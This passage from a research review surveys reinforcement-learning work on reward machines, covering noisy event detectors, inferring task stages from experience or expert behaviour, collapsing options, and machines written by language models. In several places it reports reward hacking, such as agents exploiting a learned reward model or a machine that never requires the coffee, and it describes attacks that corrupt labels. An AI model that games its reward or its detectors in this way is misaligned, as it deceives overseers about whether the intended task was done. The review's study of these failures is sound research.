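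In the running example, a mining robot on a small grid receives a reward of 1 for digging up gold and taking it to a depot, and loses 0.02 for each move. Four squares contain gold. Two others contain iron pyrite, which looks like gold but has no value. The robot can't tell the two apart and has only an estimated probability of gold for each square. The estimates for the two pyrite squares are 0.6 and 0.3.

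Li and colleagues compare three ways of tracking the stage:

- *One hard guess.* The robot treats a proposition as true if its estimated probability is at least 50%, and moves the machine accordingly. After digging in the 0.6 square, it is in the "has gold" stage with no doubt attached.
- *Independent updates.* The robot keeps a probability for every stage. At each step, the new probability of stage *u* is the sum of (old probability of *u′*) × (probability of label σ) over all pairs with δᵤ(u′, σ) = u.
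- *Direct prediction.* A model estimates the stage from the whole history, without adding up separate verdicts on each step. In the mining example, this amounts to counting only the first dig in each square.

The robot with the hard guess typically dug up pyrite from the nearby 0.6 square and went straight to the depot. The robot with independent updates dug in the same places repeatedly. Its estimated probability of having gold is 0.3 after one dig in the 0.3 square, 0.51 after two, and 1 − 0.7ᵏ after *k* digs, or about 0.97 after ten. The correct probability stays at 0.3, because the square either contains gold or doesn't, and every dig there has the same result. The robot with direct prediction dug in several squares before going to the depot, which does improve its chances of having gold.

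Repeated queries of one detector don't count as independent evidence, because a network that mistakes a wrench for a key is likely to make the same mistake on the next frame, when the picture has hardly changed. Multiplying the probabilities as if the frames were independent produces near certainty from what is effectively one doubtful reading.

Independent updates also make errors hard to correct. Li and colleagues construct a case in which a proposition is either true throughout the episode or false throughout, with equal probability. The probability that the stage is complete should be 0.5 after an uninformative first observation, then fall to 0 if the next observation reveals that the proposition is false. But the machine has no transition out of the completed stage, so no label can bring the probability below 0.5. They prove that all three methods can be exact when the agent observes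 the full state and the detector is good enough, but only direct prediction can be exact when part of the state is hidden.

They also prove that the choice of detector doesn't change which behaviour is best. The reward uses the true labels, so an ideal learner could ignore the detector and work from its own history. The mining robots had a record of the squares they had already dug, but in practice what they learned still depended on the tracking method.

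### Traffic lights, chores and coloured pillars

Li and colleagues then tested the three methods in larger environments, with neural networks as detectors:

- In Traffic Light, the agent drives along a road to collect a package and bring it home. It earns 1 for each of these stages and gets a penalty on its return if it ran a red light. Its only camera faces forward, so it can't see the light when it reverses through the intersection.
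- In Kitchen, the agent earns 1 for leaving a house once three chores are done. Each chore needs doing with probability 2/3, and the agent can't see which until it enters the kitchen. Opening the kitchen door and doing a chore each cost 0.05.
- In Colour Matching, a robot car reads the name of a colour, has to touch the pillar of that colour and no other, and then enters a portal. There are 18 possible colours.

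The detectors for each environment learned from 2,000 episodes of random behaviour with true labels. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, the detectors also kept learning from the agent's own episodes. The table gives the typical behaviour of the trained agents.

| Task | One hard guess | Independent updates | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | digs up pyrite and leaves | digs repeatedly in the same squares | digs in several squares |
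| Traffic Light | reverses through the intersection, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | does the chores | wanders around outside the kitchen | does the chores |
| Colour Matching | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

In Traffic Light, the light is red less than half the time, so when the agent reverses through the intersection, the hard guess is always "no violation" and the tracked stage does not reflect the risk. The agent receives the penalty only when it gets home.

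The Kitchen failure comes from the same error as the gold-mining one. From outside the kitchen, each chore has a 1/3 chance of being done already. Independent updates apply this chance again at every step, so after *t* steps the estimated probability that a chore is done is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ, which is 98% after ten. The agent then has no reason to take the penalty for opening the door, because it is almost certain the kitchen is clean. The hard guess led to good behaviour here by luck. It assumed that no chore was done, which was often false but sent the agent into the kitchen, where it could see which chores were done.

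Averaged over eight runs, direct prediction performed about as well in all four environments as an agent with access to the true labels. A network with memory but no reward machine made little progress in any of them. So knowing the stages helped a great deal even with a noisy detector, as long as the agent didn't treat repeated readings as independent. However, direct prediction needs training data labelled with the true stages of one particular machine, and some transitions may occur too rarely in that data to be learned.

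In Colour Matching, only direct prediction tracked the stage accurately on recorded episodes of random behaviour. The other two methods were most uncertain when the car hovered near the distance at which a pillar counts as touched. Trained agents avoided this problem by driving closer, which they had an incentive to do because the reward came from the true labels. If the detector had set the reward, an agent could have used the same ability to exploit the detector's errors. None of these experiments could show that, because the agents were both trained and scored on the true return.

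Li and colleagues also tried OpenAI's GPT-4o as a detector in Traffic Light, without further training. They showed it pictures of the grid and asked for the colour of the agent's square. On 100 fixed episodes of random behaviour, stage estimates based on its answers were nearly as accurate as those from a custom detector, and far more accurate than those from a network with random weights. They did not train an agent on its answers, so the test covers only situations reached by random behaviour, and a trained agent may reach very different ones.

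### Sensors that fail at random

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) simulates sensors that fail at a fixed rate wherever the agent is, whereas a neural network's errors depend on its input. The agents also have to infer the reward machine from labels and outcomes, so wrong labels can corrupt the list of stages as well as the agent's record of which stage it has reached.

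Even an accurate sensor produces many false alarms when the event is rare. The 2026 follow-up by Parac and colleagues works through an office grid with two coffee machines on 108 squares. The coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. When it fires, the probability that the agent has really reached a coffee machine is only

(0.99 × 2/108) ÷ (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

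Both papers set their noise levels by this last figure, the probability that a detected event is real. The sensors labeled "0.9" and "0.8" are therefore much more accurate than those numbers suggest. On that map, a sensor at the 0.8 level must be right about 99.5% of the time.

Parać and colleagues tested levels of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, first with noise only on the sensor for the first stage. On three office tasks, agents that inferred their machines often did as well as agents with correct hand-written ones, after a similar number of episodes. The exceptions were the noisiest version of a coffee-and-mail task and the two noisiest versions of a task with four locations in a fixed order. With noise on every sensor, the coffee task at level 0.5 didn't finish within 24 hours. Parać and colleagues consider the method reliable only up to a limit of about 0.75, because training times rise quickly beyond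 it.

Parac and colleagues replaced the table of values with a neural network and added three tasks in water world, the box of moving coloured balls. They again varied the noise on the first stage's sensor, using settings of 1.0 (no noise), 0.9 and 0.8.

| Task | With inferred machine | With a method that takes labels at face value |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | succeeds at all levels | good without noise, much worse with it |
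| Coffee and mail, then office | succeeds at all levels | good without noise, much worse with it |
| Four locations in order | succeeds at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | good without noise, fails with it |
| Red, green, blue balls in order | succeeds at all levels | good without noise, much worse with it |
| Same balls, blue at any point | succeeds at all levels | worse with noise |
| Four balls in order | succeeds at all levels | fails even without noise |

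The last failure in the right-hand column had a different cause. The older method had to fit all conflicting examples at once and ran out of time.

Noise hurts performance more on longer tasks. At a noise level of 0.8, agents did well on sequences of up to three locations, began to struggle at four and got much worse at five. To infer the machine, the method needs some successful episodes with no wrong labels, and the share of such episodes shrinks exponentially with the number of stages. If each stage had an 80% chance of a clean label, about half of the three-stage episodes would be clean, but only about a third of the five-stage ones.

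In a more realistic test on the coffee task, Parac and colleagues used simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes as detectors. The classifiers' average F1 score, which combines missed events and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.59 for the decorations that the agent must avoid to 0.95 for the mail. Agents ended with mediocre performance even when they had the correct machine, and agents that inferred it did slightly worse. Such classifiers repeat the same error on the same input, so an agent could learn to visit squares that trigger a useful error. Parac and colleagues didn't check for this.

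These agents earn reward from uncertain labels: at each step, the reward is the rise in the estimated probability that the task is complete, minus the rise in the estimated probability that it has failed. Parac and colleagues treat each reading as independent evidence, and acknowledge the flaw that Li and colleagues had found in doing so. In their example, an agent that stays at the coffee machine for three readings sees its probability of having coffee go from 0.65 to 0.88 to 0.96, although it has learned nothing new. They report that this had little practical effect, possibly because the sensor had the same failure rate everywhere, so no location was easier to exploit than another. An agent could still gain reward by waiting for a false alarm, but the experiments didn't test whether any agent waited on purpose. The reported scores are undiscounted returns without shaping bonuses, and the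 description of this measure doesn't specify whether it used the true labels.

### When the agent's own labels set its reward

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li et al., 2025) uses a design that can expose an agent exploiting its detector. The agent first learns a labelling function from a fixed set of labelled recordings. It then trains on a reward machine it hasn't seen before, using rewards computed from its own labels. Only the final evaluation uses the true labels, so the training reward and the measure of true task performance come from different sources.

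The experiments used two simulated environments. GeoGrid is an 8-by-8 grid with six coloured shapes, and its recordings were 5,000 episodes of random moves. DrawerWorld has a robot gripper, two drawers and three boxes. People made its 350 recordings by steering the gripper by hand, and they handled at most one box per recording.

The main comparison is with a whole-task reward model. This is a single network trained on the same recordings to predict the reward for each complete task directly, without separate labels for the propositions. It had the advantage of knowing in advance which tasks would come up. Two other baselines imitated the recordings, one guided by a temporal logic formula and the other trained for the specific tasks. The six tasks in the table were:

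- Sequence: visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in that order.
- Loop: repeat that sequence as often as possible.
- Logic: visit all six objects, with red ones before blue ones and blue ones before green ones.
- Safety: visit one object of each colour in a set order without touching a triangle.
- Lift-Red-Box: hold up the red box for as long as possible.
- Show-Green-Box: open the drawer if the green box is inside, then lift the box.

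The figures are average returns under the true labels over five training runs. The maximum is 1, except for Loop and Lift-Red-Box, where the agent earns 1 for each repetition.

| Task | Learned labels | Learned labels, no shaping | Whole-task reward model | Imitation with formula | Imitation by task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Loop | 5.36 | 4.68 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
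| Logic | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 1.00 | 0.23 | −0.14 | −0.84 | −0.85 |
| Lift-Red-Box | 1,538 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Show-Green-Box | 0.61 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a seventh task, the gripper had to pick up the red, blue and green boxes in turn. None of the recordings contained a success, but the agent with learned labels learned to do it, while every method in the other columns scored 0. In Lift-Red-Box, the agent held the box about twice as long as in the best recording, which scored 736.

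The whole-task reward model failed differently in the two environments. In most GeoGrid tasks, it predicted almost no reward for any behaviour, so the agent had nothing to learn from. In DrawerWorld, it predicted large rewards for behaviour that earned almost no true reward. The agent learned to collect these predicted rewards, which is reward hacking, and its final return was high according to the model but near zero according to the true labels.

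With learned labels, the agent's own reward was almost perfectly accurate in GeoGrid, and in every task the true return rose along with that reward. The agent could look for errors in its labels, but any it may have found didn't add enough reward to draw it away from the task.

The comparison is good evidence that stages can make a learned reward harder to exploit, but part of the advantage comes from the data. The recordings contained many examples of each proposition and few or no examples of the complete tasks. A set with many successful episodes would have given the whole-task model more examples to learn from. But designers often face this shortage, because recordings of a lifted box are easier to get than recordings of every sequence of lifted boxes that someone might ask for.

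Shaping was essential in DrawerWorld, where a random agent almost never opens a drawer or lifts a box. The agent received bonuses for getting closer to making the next proposition true, based on value estimates from the recordings. Bonuses that depended only on the machine's state weren't enough, because the agent never reached the second state to collect one. Li and colleagues left the discount factor out of the bonuses because this worked much better in practice, though they note that it gives up some theoretical guarantees. Without the discount factor, the bonuses no longer have the exact potential-based form, so the agent can again make a small gain by repeating a cycle of states.

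The true-task measure runs the same reward machine on the true labels, so it reveals wrong labels but not a wrong stage order. The "true" labels themselves came from hand-written code. A formal language is precise about how propositions combine, but Li and colleagues write that "ambiguity in the propositions themselves remains a concern". For example, a formula can't determine how high the gripper must raise a box before it counts as lifted. They add that if the learned labels are wrong in some states, the specification no longer matches what people intended, and that an attacker could craft inputs to cause such errors.

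### Deliberate tampering

In the thesis *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari (2023) proposes "blinding attacks", meant to make an agent with an optimal policy perform badly, and tests them in three simulated environments where the agent sees only part of the state. According to Parac and colleagues, wrong labels can make agents with reward machines skip necessary stages or pursue the wrong ones.

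An attacker can choose the moment when an error does the most damage, so such tests can reveal weaknesses that random noise would rarely expose. These tests can't show whether an agent would learn to cause errors for its own benefit, because the agent finishes training before the attack begins.

### False alarms and missed events

A designer tuning a detector needs to know whether false alarms or missed events do more harm, but none of these experiments varies the two separately. Parac and colleagues, for example, always gave their simulated sensors the same error rate for both.

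Even when a sensor is equally likely to err in either direction on each reading, it can produce more false alarms than misses. The coffee sensor at level 0.8 is wrong on about 0.5% of readings. If the agent spends 100 steps away from any coffee machine, the chance of at least one false alarm is more than one in three. At the coffee machine, the sensor has about a 0.5% chance of missing the coffee, and the agent can usually correct a miss by staying for another step. Missing a momentary event, such as touching a moving ball, is harder to correct because the event is harder to repeat.

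When Parac and colleagues made all the relevant sensors in the coffee task noisy, agents with the correct hand-written machine did worse than agents that had inferred a machine from noisy data. At each step, there was a small probability of falsely detecting both coffee and the office, which takes the correct machine straight to its accepting state. These probabilities added up, and an episode ended as soon as the estimated probability of having finished or failed reached one half, so episodes could end before the agent had delivered anything. The inferred machine accumulated this probability more slowly, which made it better suited to the noisy sensors even though its stages described the task less accurately.

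Missed events can be just as damaging if there are enough of them. In the same task with noise at level 0.8, Parac and colleagues tried counting an event as real only if its probability exceeded a fixed threshold. A threshold of 0.7 worked well. At 0.9, the method rejected every detection, so it couldn't infer a machine.

The balance also depends on whether the event is something to achieve or avoid. When the agent with the hard guess reversed through a red light, its stage estimate missed the violation, but it still got the penalty because the true labels set the reward. If the detector had set the reward, the agent would have escaped the penalty. Training on a detector's output pushes an agent towards false alarms for rewarded stages and missed events for penalised ones. It pushes the agent away from the opposite errors, because an agent that gets no credit for a completed stage has a reason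 to try again in a way the detector recognises.

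## Experiments with stages learned from experience

Most of the agents described so far received their stages from a person or a planner. If nobody can list the stages in advance, an algorithm can try to infer them from recorded episodes, as Parac and colleagues did with noisy labels. Some algorithms search for a reward machine that explains the labels and rewards the agent has seen. Others use no propositions, and their neural networks learn subgoals during training.

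### Guessing a machine and correcting it

Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, alternate between guessing a machine and training on it. The agent receives labels and rewards but doesn't know the rule that connects them. The algorithm works in a loop:

1. Start with a simple hypothesis, such as a machine with one state that always pays 0.
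2. Train the agent with one Q-table for each state of the hypothesis.
3. After each episode, run the hypothesis on the episode's labels and compare its rewards with those the agent actually received.
4. If they differ, store the episode, find the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards of every stored episode, and return to step 2.

In the coffee task from the office grid, the loop could run as follows.

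| Stored episodes | Smallest machine that fits |
|---|---|
| none | one state, always pays 0 |
| coffee, office: reward 1 | one state, pays 1 at the office |
| the same, plus office only: reward 0 | two states, changes state at the coffee machine and then pays 1 at the office |

The machine in the second row is wrong, but an agent that follows it will go straight to the office and receive no reward. That episode provides the evidence needed to correct the machine.

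The machine should be small because one with a separate state for every step of every stored episode would fit those episodes perfectly but predict nothing about new ones. Finding the smallest machine is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large cases. The exact version of the algorithm uses a logic solver to check whether one state is enough, then two, and so on. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues used a faster method that may miss the smallest machine. It starts with a tree of all stored episodes and merges states as long as the result still fits the episodes.

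With the exact search, they prove that the algorithm eventually finds a machine that gives the right reward for every label sequence that can occur, and that the agent's policy becomes optimal. The proof requires episodes of at least 2ᵐ⁺¹(n + 1) − 1 steps, for *m* environment states and *n* machine states. For an office grid with 108 squares and a four-state machine, that means more than 10³³ steps per episode. The experiments succeeded with episodes of 1,000 steps, which the proof does not cover.

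The hardest test was a driving task. At intersections, the car had to stop for exactly one time unit if it was on an ordinary road and not stop if it was on a priority road. Its only reward was 1, given at the end if it arrived without a violation. The two baselines were a Q-learning agent with a record of which labels had occurred and a hierarchical agent with one subtask per label.

| World | With an inferred machine | Both baselines |
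|---|---|---|
| Driving | optimal within 100,000 steps | near 0 after 2 million |
| Office grid | optimal within 150,000 steps | 60% of optimal after 200,000 |
| Crafting grid | optimal within 400,000 steps | 50% of optimal after 600,000 |

The machine inferred for the driving task differed from the one that generated the rewards, but both produced the same rewards for every label sequence that could occur on the map.

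Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020) use a similar loop in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* for tasks that end in success or failure. Their automaton has an accepting and a rejecting state, and the algorithm searches for a new automaton only when the current one misclassifies an episode. The search uses ILASP, a system that learns logic programs from examples, which the earlier conference paper *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also uses. In several grid worlds and continuous environments, agents with learned automata earned about as much reward on average as agents with handcrafted ones.

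So in small tasks, an agent may lose little if an algorithm finds the stages. But according to *FORM* (2025), learning a reward machine quickly becomes infeasible as the number of states, propositions or alternative conditions on a transition grows.

### Machines that serve as memory

A reward machine can predict every reward and still be useless to the agent. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three rooms along a hallway, where the agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in one room makes a cookie appear at random in one of the other two, and eating the cookie gives a reward of 1. The smallest machine that predicts the rewards has a single state and gives that reward whenever the agent eats a cookie. It doesn't record whether the agent has pressed the button or which room it has already checked.

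Door Key has the same problem. The wall has no gap, so every agent that reaches the goal has already used the key and the door. A one-state machine that gives a reward for reaching the goal therefore fits every possible episode, and it contains none of the stages that would help the agent learn.

Toro Icarte and colleagues instead search for a machine that predicts the next label. For each combination of machine state and current label, they count how many different labels came next in the recordings. The machine's score is the sum of the logarithms of these counts over all recorded steps, and lower is better. For example, an agent entering the green room may or may not find a cookie, so two labels are possible. If the machine's state records that the blue room was empty after the button press, only one is possible. The best machine for this task has four states: no cookie, cookie in an unknown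 room, cookie in the green room and cookie in the blue room.

They tested the method on the cookie task and two others. In one, a symbol and sometimes an arrow indicated which object the agent had to visit and in which room. In the other, the agent had to find two keys and open two doors, and could carry only one key at a time. The method began with 200,000 random steps and searched for a better machine whenever a label appeared that the current machine had ruled out.

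Agents with learned machines reached the optimal policy on the cookie task and came close on the symbol task. On the two-key task, agents that shared experience between machine states did considerably better than those that didn't. Four neural-network agents with other forms of memory made little progress on any task, even though they received the same labels and the comparison favoured them by setting their best result against the new method's median.

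This search can miss useful information because it considers only which labels are possible, not how likely they are. In another example, a hidden force usually pushes the agent down when it tries to move up, and a button turns the force off. The agent should press the button before going for the cookie. But it can sometimes reach the cookie without doing so, so pressing the button changes how likely the labels are without changing which ones can occur. The search may therefore not keep track of whether the button was pressed.

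### What the recordings leave open

Suppose an agent must bring both coffee and mail to the office, and the recordings contain only these episodes:

- coffee, mail, office: reward 1
- coffee, office: reward 0
- office: reward 0

The correct machine needs four states before delivery, one each for carrying nothing, coffee, mail and both. But the smallest machine that fits the recordings has only two, and it changes state when the agent gets the mail, then gives a reward of 1 at the office. It fits because the agent never fetched mail without coffee in these recordings. An agent trained on this machine's reward would leave the coffee behind and still earn the full specified reward, which is reward hacking caused by a pattern in the recordings.

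A larger, over-rigid machine that requires coffee before mail fits too.

The method of Xu and colleagues can correct both errors because the agent keeps receiving rewards from the environment, which a fixed set of recordings can't provide. If the agent delivered only the mail, it would receive a reward of 0, which would rule out the two-state machine. But the agent still has to try the sequence that reveals the error, and it needs a first success to get started. Until then, a machine that always gives a reward of 0 fits all of the agent's experience and provides no guidance.

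All of these methods also assume that the environment's rewards or success signals are correct. Given the scores from CoastRunners, an algorithm could at best infer a machine that rewards hitting the same targets every time they reappear, which would reproduce the fault in the original reward.

### Recovering the stages from an expert

If there is no reward to learn from, an expert's behaviour can take its place. In *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022) first infer a machine's states and transitions from demonstrations, using the label-prediction score of Toro Icarte and colleagues. They then estimate the rewards that would explain the expert's choices.

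Their method and two older ones all succeeded on an office task with a single destination, but only theirs succeeded on four tasks with several stages. They trained the agents on the estimated reward and scored them on the true one, so the scores reflect performance on the intended task rather than on the estimate. However, all the demonstrations were optimal, and the method must be given a labelling function and assumes that the inferred machine records everything the agent needs to remember.

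Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, work out when such a recovery is possible. Suppose an expert in the office grid stands on the same square twice, heading for the coffee machine the first time and the office the second. The histories leading up to those two moments must belong to different stages, because within one stage the expert's policy on that square would be the same. The algorithm collects such pairs of histories and looks for the smallest reward machine that assigns the two histories in each pair to different stages.

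It needs the environment's dynamics, the labels, an upper limit *u* on the number of machine states, and the expert's action probabilities after every possible history up to a certain length. The expert must also follow a particular kind of optimal policy that keeps some randomness in its actions. For an environment with |S| states, histories of length

|S| × u²

are always enough. The algorithm then finds a machine whose optimal policy matches the expert's behaviour in that environment. In a 16-square grid with a four-state patrol machine, the formula gives 256 steps, but histories of six steps were enough in practice. The algorithm found six machines, which differed only in the numbering of their states.

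It was less successful on a task with a forbidden condition. A robot had to stack blocks in arrangement *a* and then *b*, without passing through arrangement *d*. Success earned a reward of 1 at every later step, and passing through *d* led to a reward of 0 forever. In both final states the robot's actions no longer affected its reward, so the expert acted at random and its behaviour did not show which outcome it had been trying to avoid. More than 1,000 four-state machines fit the data, as did a machine with three states, one fewer than the true machine.

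*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), a later paper by the same group, drops the assumption that the labels are known. The algorithm has to work out both the machine and which squares share a label. In a 16-square warehouse, the expert repeatedly visited a pick-up point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. With histories of three steps, more than 150,000 solutions fit. With nine steps, 12 were left, all the correct solution under different names. A person still has to interpret the result, because the algorithm can separate the pick-up square from the danger zone but can't determine what either one means.

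The number of histories grows exponentially with their length. For a patrol task on an equally small grid, nine-step histories gave about 414 million pairs of histories to keep apart, and these took up 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues reduced this by asking about the expert's behaviour only where the remaining candidates disagreed most, ideally splitting them in half. This cut the number of pairs to about 292,000 and halved the computing time. They describe the work as a foundation for practical methods, since it still needs a finite environment and access to the expert's policy.

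Both papers recover a machine only up to the policy it produces in one environment, and machines that produce the same policy there may produce different ones on another map. For instance, a machine that gives reward only for reaching the goal works in Door Key, but on a map with a gap in the wall, the agent could skip the key and still get the reward.

### Machines without a labelling function

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, by Krug and Neider, puts the test for each stage inside the machine. Each transition tests the environment's state directly, for example with the condition 5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6, instead of relying on a label such as *office*. If a person supplies the machine, tabular Q-learning is still guaranteed to converge. In the experiments, Q-learning with a supplied symbolic machine performed exactly as well as Q-learning with an equivalent ordinary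 reward machine.

A loop like that of Xu and colleagues can also learn the machine. In the more demanding version, a person specifies only the general form of the conditions, such as a range for each coordinate, and how many conditions each state may use. A solver then finds both the numbers and the transitions. The method can find the right conditions only if they have the chosen form, so a rectangular template could not exactly match a circular goal area.

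Krug and Neider tested the method on two office tasks, each in a discrete and a continuous version. They also tested it on a version of Mountain Car in which the car had to climb the right hill, return to the middle and nearly stop, then climb the left hill. Agents that learned their machines reached the best possible score in the discrete tasks and good but not optimal scores in the continuous ones. Agents given the correct machine also fell short of the optimum in the continuous tasks, so errors in the learned machines can't be the only cause of the shortfall.

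They also compared the learned machines for one office task with the machine that had produced the rewards. In the discrete version, the learned machine gave the same rewards as the original on every possible run. In the continuous version, the edges of the first target area were off by at most about 0.002 on a square one unit wide. This error did little harm here, but an agent could in principle earn the learned machine's reward just outside the true target. In this method, the environment's own reward would reveal the error once the agent went there.

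*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) learns both the symbols and the automaton from raw observations. Its method generally outperformed agents whose only memory was a recurrent neural network. The method was given the correct number of symbols in the experiments, which a designer usually wouldn't know.

### Options that collapse

An agent can also learn useful sub-behaviours without any symbols. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2017) demonstrates this with options, the multi-step skills introduced by Sutton and colleagues. The designer chooses only the number of options. The agent learns how each one acts and when it ends, using only the reward for the whole task.

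The rule for learning when to end an option uses the same two values as the interruption rule, Q(s, o) for continuing and V(s) for choosing again. Training raises the probability of ending more when V(s) − Q(s, o) is larger. But if the agent always chooses the best option, V(s) is the highest of the options' values, so the difference is never negative and training can make an option end sooner but never later. Options may eventually shrink to a single step, leaving an ordinary agent that picks one action at a time.

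Bacon and colleagues found that their options became shorter during training on Atari games, so they added a small margin in favour of continuing. Suppose the current option is worth 10.00 and another is worth 10.02. The agent learns to switch if there is no margin, but a margin of 0.05 makes it learn to continue. Harb and colleagues (2018), in *When Waiting Is Not an Option*, treat this margin as the cost of making a decision. If the margin is too large, the agent never switches and uses one option for everything.

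One option can also take over without any such cost, because its neural network policy may be able to perform the whole task and the task reward is no higher when options divide the work. In *Attention Option-Critic*, Chunduru and Precup (2022) report both kinds of collapse in the original method. They let each option learn to focus on different parts of the observation, which produced more varied options and prevented both kinds of collapse in a four-room grid and in Atari games.

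Learning from recordings has a similar problem. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Options via Compression*, point out that many ways of dividing the same recordings into skills, including degenerate ones, explain them equally well. They penalize skills that need long descriptions, much as Xu and colleagues prefer small machines. The resulting skills helped agents learn new tasks from less experience. In all these cases, a good score doesn't show that an agent has learned meaningful stages, because an agent with collapsed options can also score well.

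### Goals set by another network

Feudal methods split the agent into a manager that sets subgoals and a worker that earns reward for reaching them. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets et al., 2017) describes a manager whose subgoals are directions in a space the network learns, which makes them hard for a person to interpret.

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) uses subgoals that are easier to interpret. Every few steps, the higher level of a simulated robot's controller picks a desired change in the robot's position and posture, and the lower level gets more reward the closer the robot comes to achieving it. As the lower level improves, the same subgoal leads to different behaviour, so old experience becomes misleading. The method corrects for this by replacing each old subgoal with one that would make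 the current lower level act as the robot did at the time. The robot learned to push blocks out of its way and reach a target after a few million steps.

But a hierarchy can help without finding good stages. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* On simulated walking tasks, they trained an ordinary agent on the experience that a hierarchical agent had collected, and found that most of the hierarchy's benefit came from better exploration. Simpler agents that explored similarly, by following one course of action for several steps, performed about as well as the hierarchy. Success on such tasks is therefore weak evidence that the subgoals match the task's structure.

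### How the two approaches compare

None of these studies trains both an inferred reward machine and a hierarchy that finds its own subgoals on the same task. Xu and colleagues come closest with their hierarchical baseline, but its subtasks came from the labels. Comparing the steps needed to learn a small grid task with those needed for a walking robot gives little evidence about which approach learns faster.

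| | Inferred reward machines | Hierarchies without symbols |
|---|---|---|
| What a person can inspect | stages and the conditions between them | when options end, or target positions if the subgoals use them |
| What people must supply | labels or condition templates, plus rewards or expert behaviour | a task reward and settings such as the number of options |
| Final performance against hand-written stages | similar in small tasks | no direct comparison in these studies |

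Reward hacking is easier to find in a machine that people can inspect. A person could look at the two-state delivery machine and notice that it never requires coffee. Nobody could see that omission in a network's weights, though a test run might reveal it.

Few of the experiments would have revealed a wrong task reward. Xu and colleagues, Toro Icarte and colleagues, and Krug and Neider all trained and scored their agents on the environment's reward. Krug and Neider also compared the learned machine with the true one, which can expose a wrong stage even when the score is high. Among the methods for inferring machines, only Saqur and colleagues scored agents on a reward the agents hadn't trained on. In the robot hierarchies, the lower level is rewarded for meeting subgoals, so testing whether the robot reaches the target is a separate check on that reward. It isn't a separate check on the higher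 level's reward, which is for reaching the same target.

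## Experiments with stages written by language models

Inferring stages from experience takes many episodes, and most methods need a reward that is already correct. A language model can instead write the stages from a description of the task before the agent takes a step. Its training data includes a lot of text about keys and doors, but it may describe a typical door instead of the one in the environment.

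### Automata as advice

Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, limited the harm from such mistakes by using the model's stages only as advice. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer as an expert on American traffic rules and then to turn its answer into an automaton, with propositions such as "the light is green". The automaton is a guess about which label sequences can lead to reward. They used it to narrow the search for a reward machine, in a loop like that of Xu and colleagues, but not to give reward.

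If the agent earns a reward for a sequence that the automaton rejects, the algorithm adds the sequence to the prompt and has the language model generate a new automaton. After a fixed number of requests, the algorithm learns the machine without advice. The advice sped up learning by 30% in two case studies.

This check can detect an automaton that is too strict but not one that accepts too much, such as one that lets a car turn on red. Such an automaton can only slow learning, because the environment's reward still determines what the agent learns.

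### How ARM-FM builds a specification

Creus Castanyer and colleagues give the language model more control, since its machine pays the agent directly. Their method has five steps:

1. A prompt describes the environment, the mission and the available actions. It asks for a small machine whose events are yes-or-no functions of the environment's state.
2. A generator model writes the machine, and a critic model looks for missing events, unreachable states and badly chosen payments. They repeat this for several rounds, and a person can replace the critic in any of them.
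3. A model writes a Python function for each event, using a list of permitted attributes such as the agent's position and the object it is carrying. Another critic checks the code.
4. A model writes an instruction for each stage, such as "pick up a blue key". A text encoder turns the instruction into a vector *z*, so that similar instructions get similar vectors.
5. The agent trains on the environment's reward plus the machine's reward. Its policy, π(a | s, z), receives the current stage's vector along with the state.

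Like UnlockPickup and the robot tasks described earlier, KeyCorridor, where the agent searches side rooms for a key, needed human corrections. The first reward machine gave rewards too rarely, so a person suggested rewarding the agent for crossing doors or entering new rooms. Door Key and a Minecraft-like task needed no corrections. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may need less help.

### Results with generated machines

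Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained each agent three times. In the grid worlds, they compared their agent with the same learner without a machine, a learner with a curiosity bonus, and a language model that chose the actions itself.

| Tasks | Result with the generated machine |
|---|---|
| Door Key, several sizes, fixed and random maps | higher reward than every baseline |
| UnlockToUnlock, BlockedUnlockPickup, KeyCorridor | near-perfect reward, while the baselines made no progress |
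| Minecraft-like world: wood, stone, iron, diamond | consistently found the diamond, while the same learner without a machine made little progress |
| Robot arm | higher success than the same learner without a machine on most tasks |

For UnlockToUnlock, where the agent has to get through two locked doors, they also plotted the machine's reward and task success separately. The machine's reward rose first, and success rose sharply once the agent had learned the whole sequence of stages. If the agent had been hacking the stage rewards, success would have stayed low.

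None of these baselines used a hand-written machine. The results are good evidence that generated stages help when the final reward is rare, but they don't show whether a person would have written better ones.

An ablation tested the stage vectors and the stage rewards separately. A single agent trained on up to ten tasks at once in XLand-MiniGrid, a grid world where objects can turn into other objects. Without either one, success fell as the number of tasks grew. Stage vectors alone helped little. Stage rewards alone allowed the agent to learn several tasks, but it struggled because it couldn't tell which stage was active. With both, success remained high on ten tasks. In another demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks solved a third that combined familiar stages, without more training.

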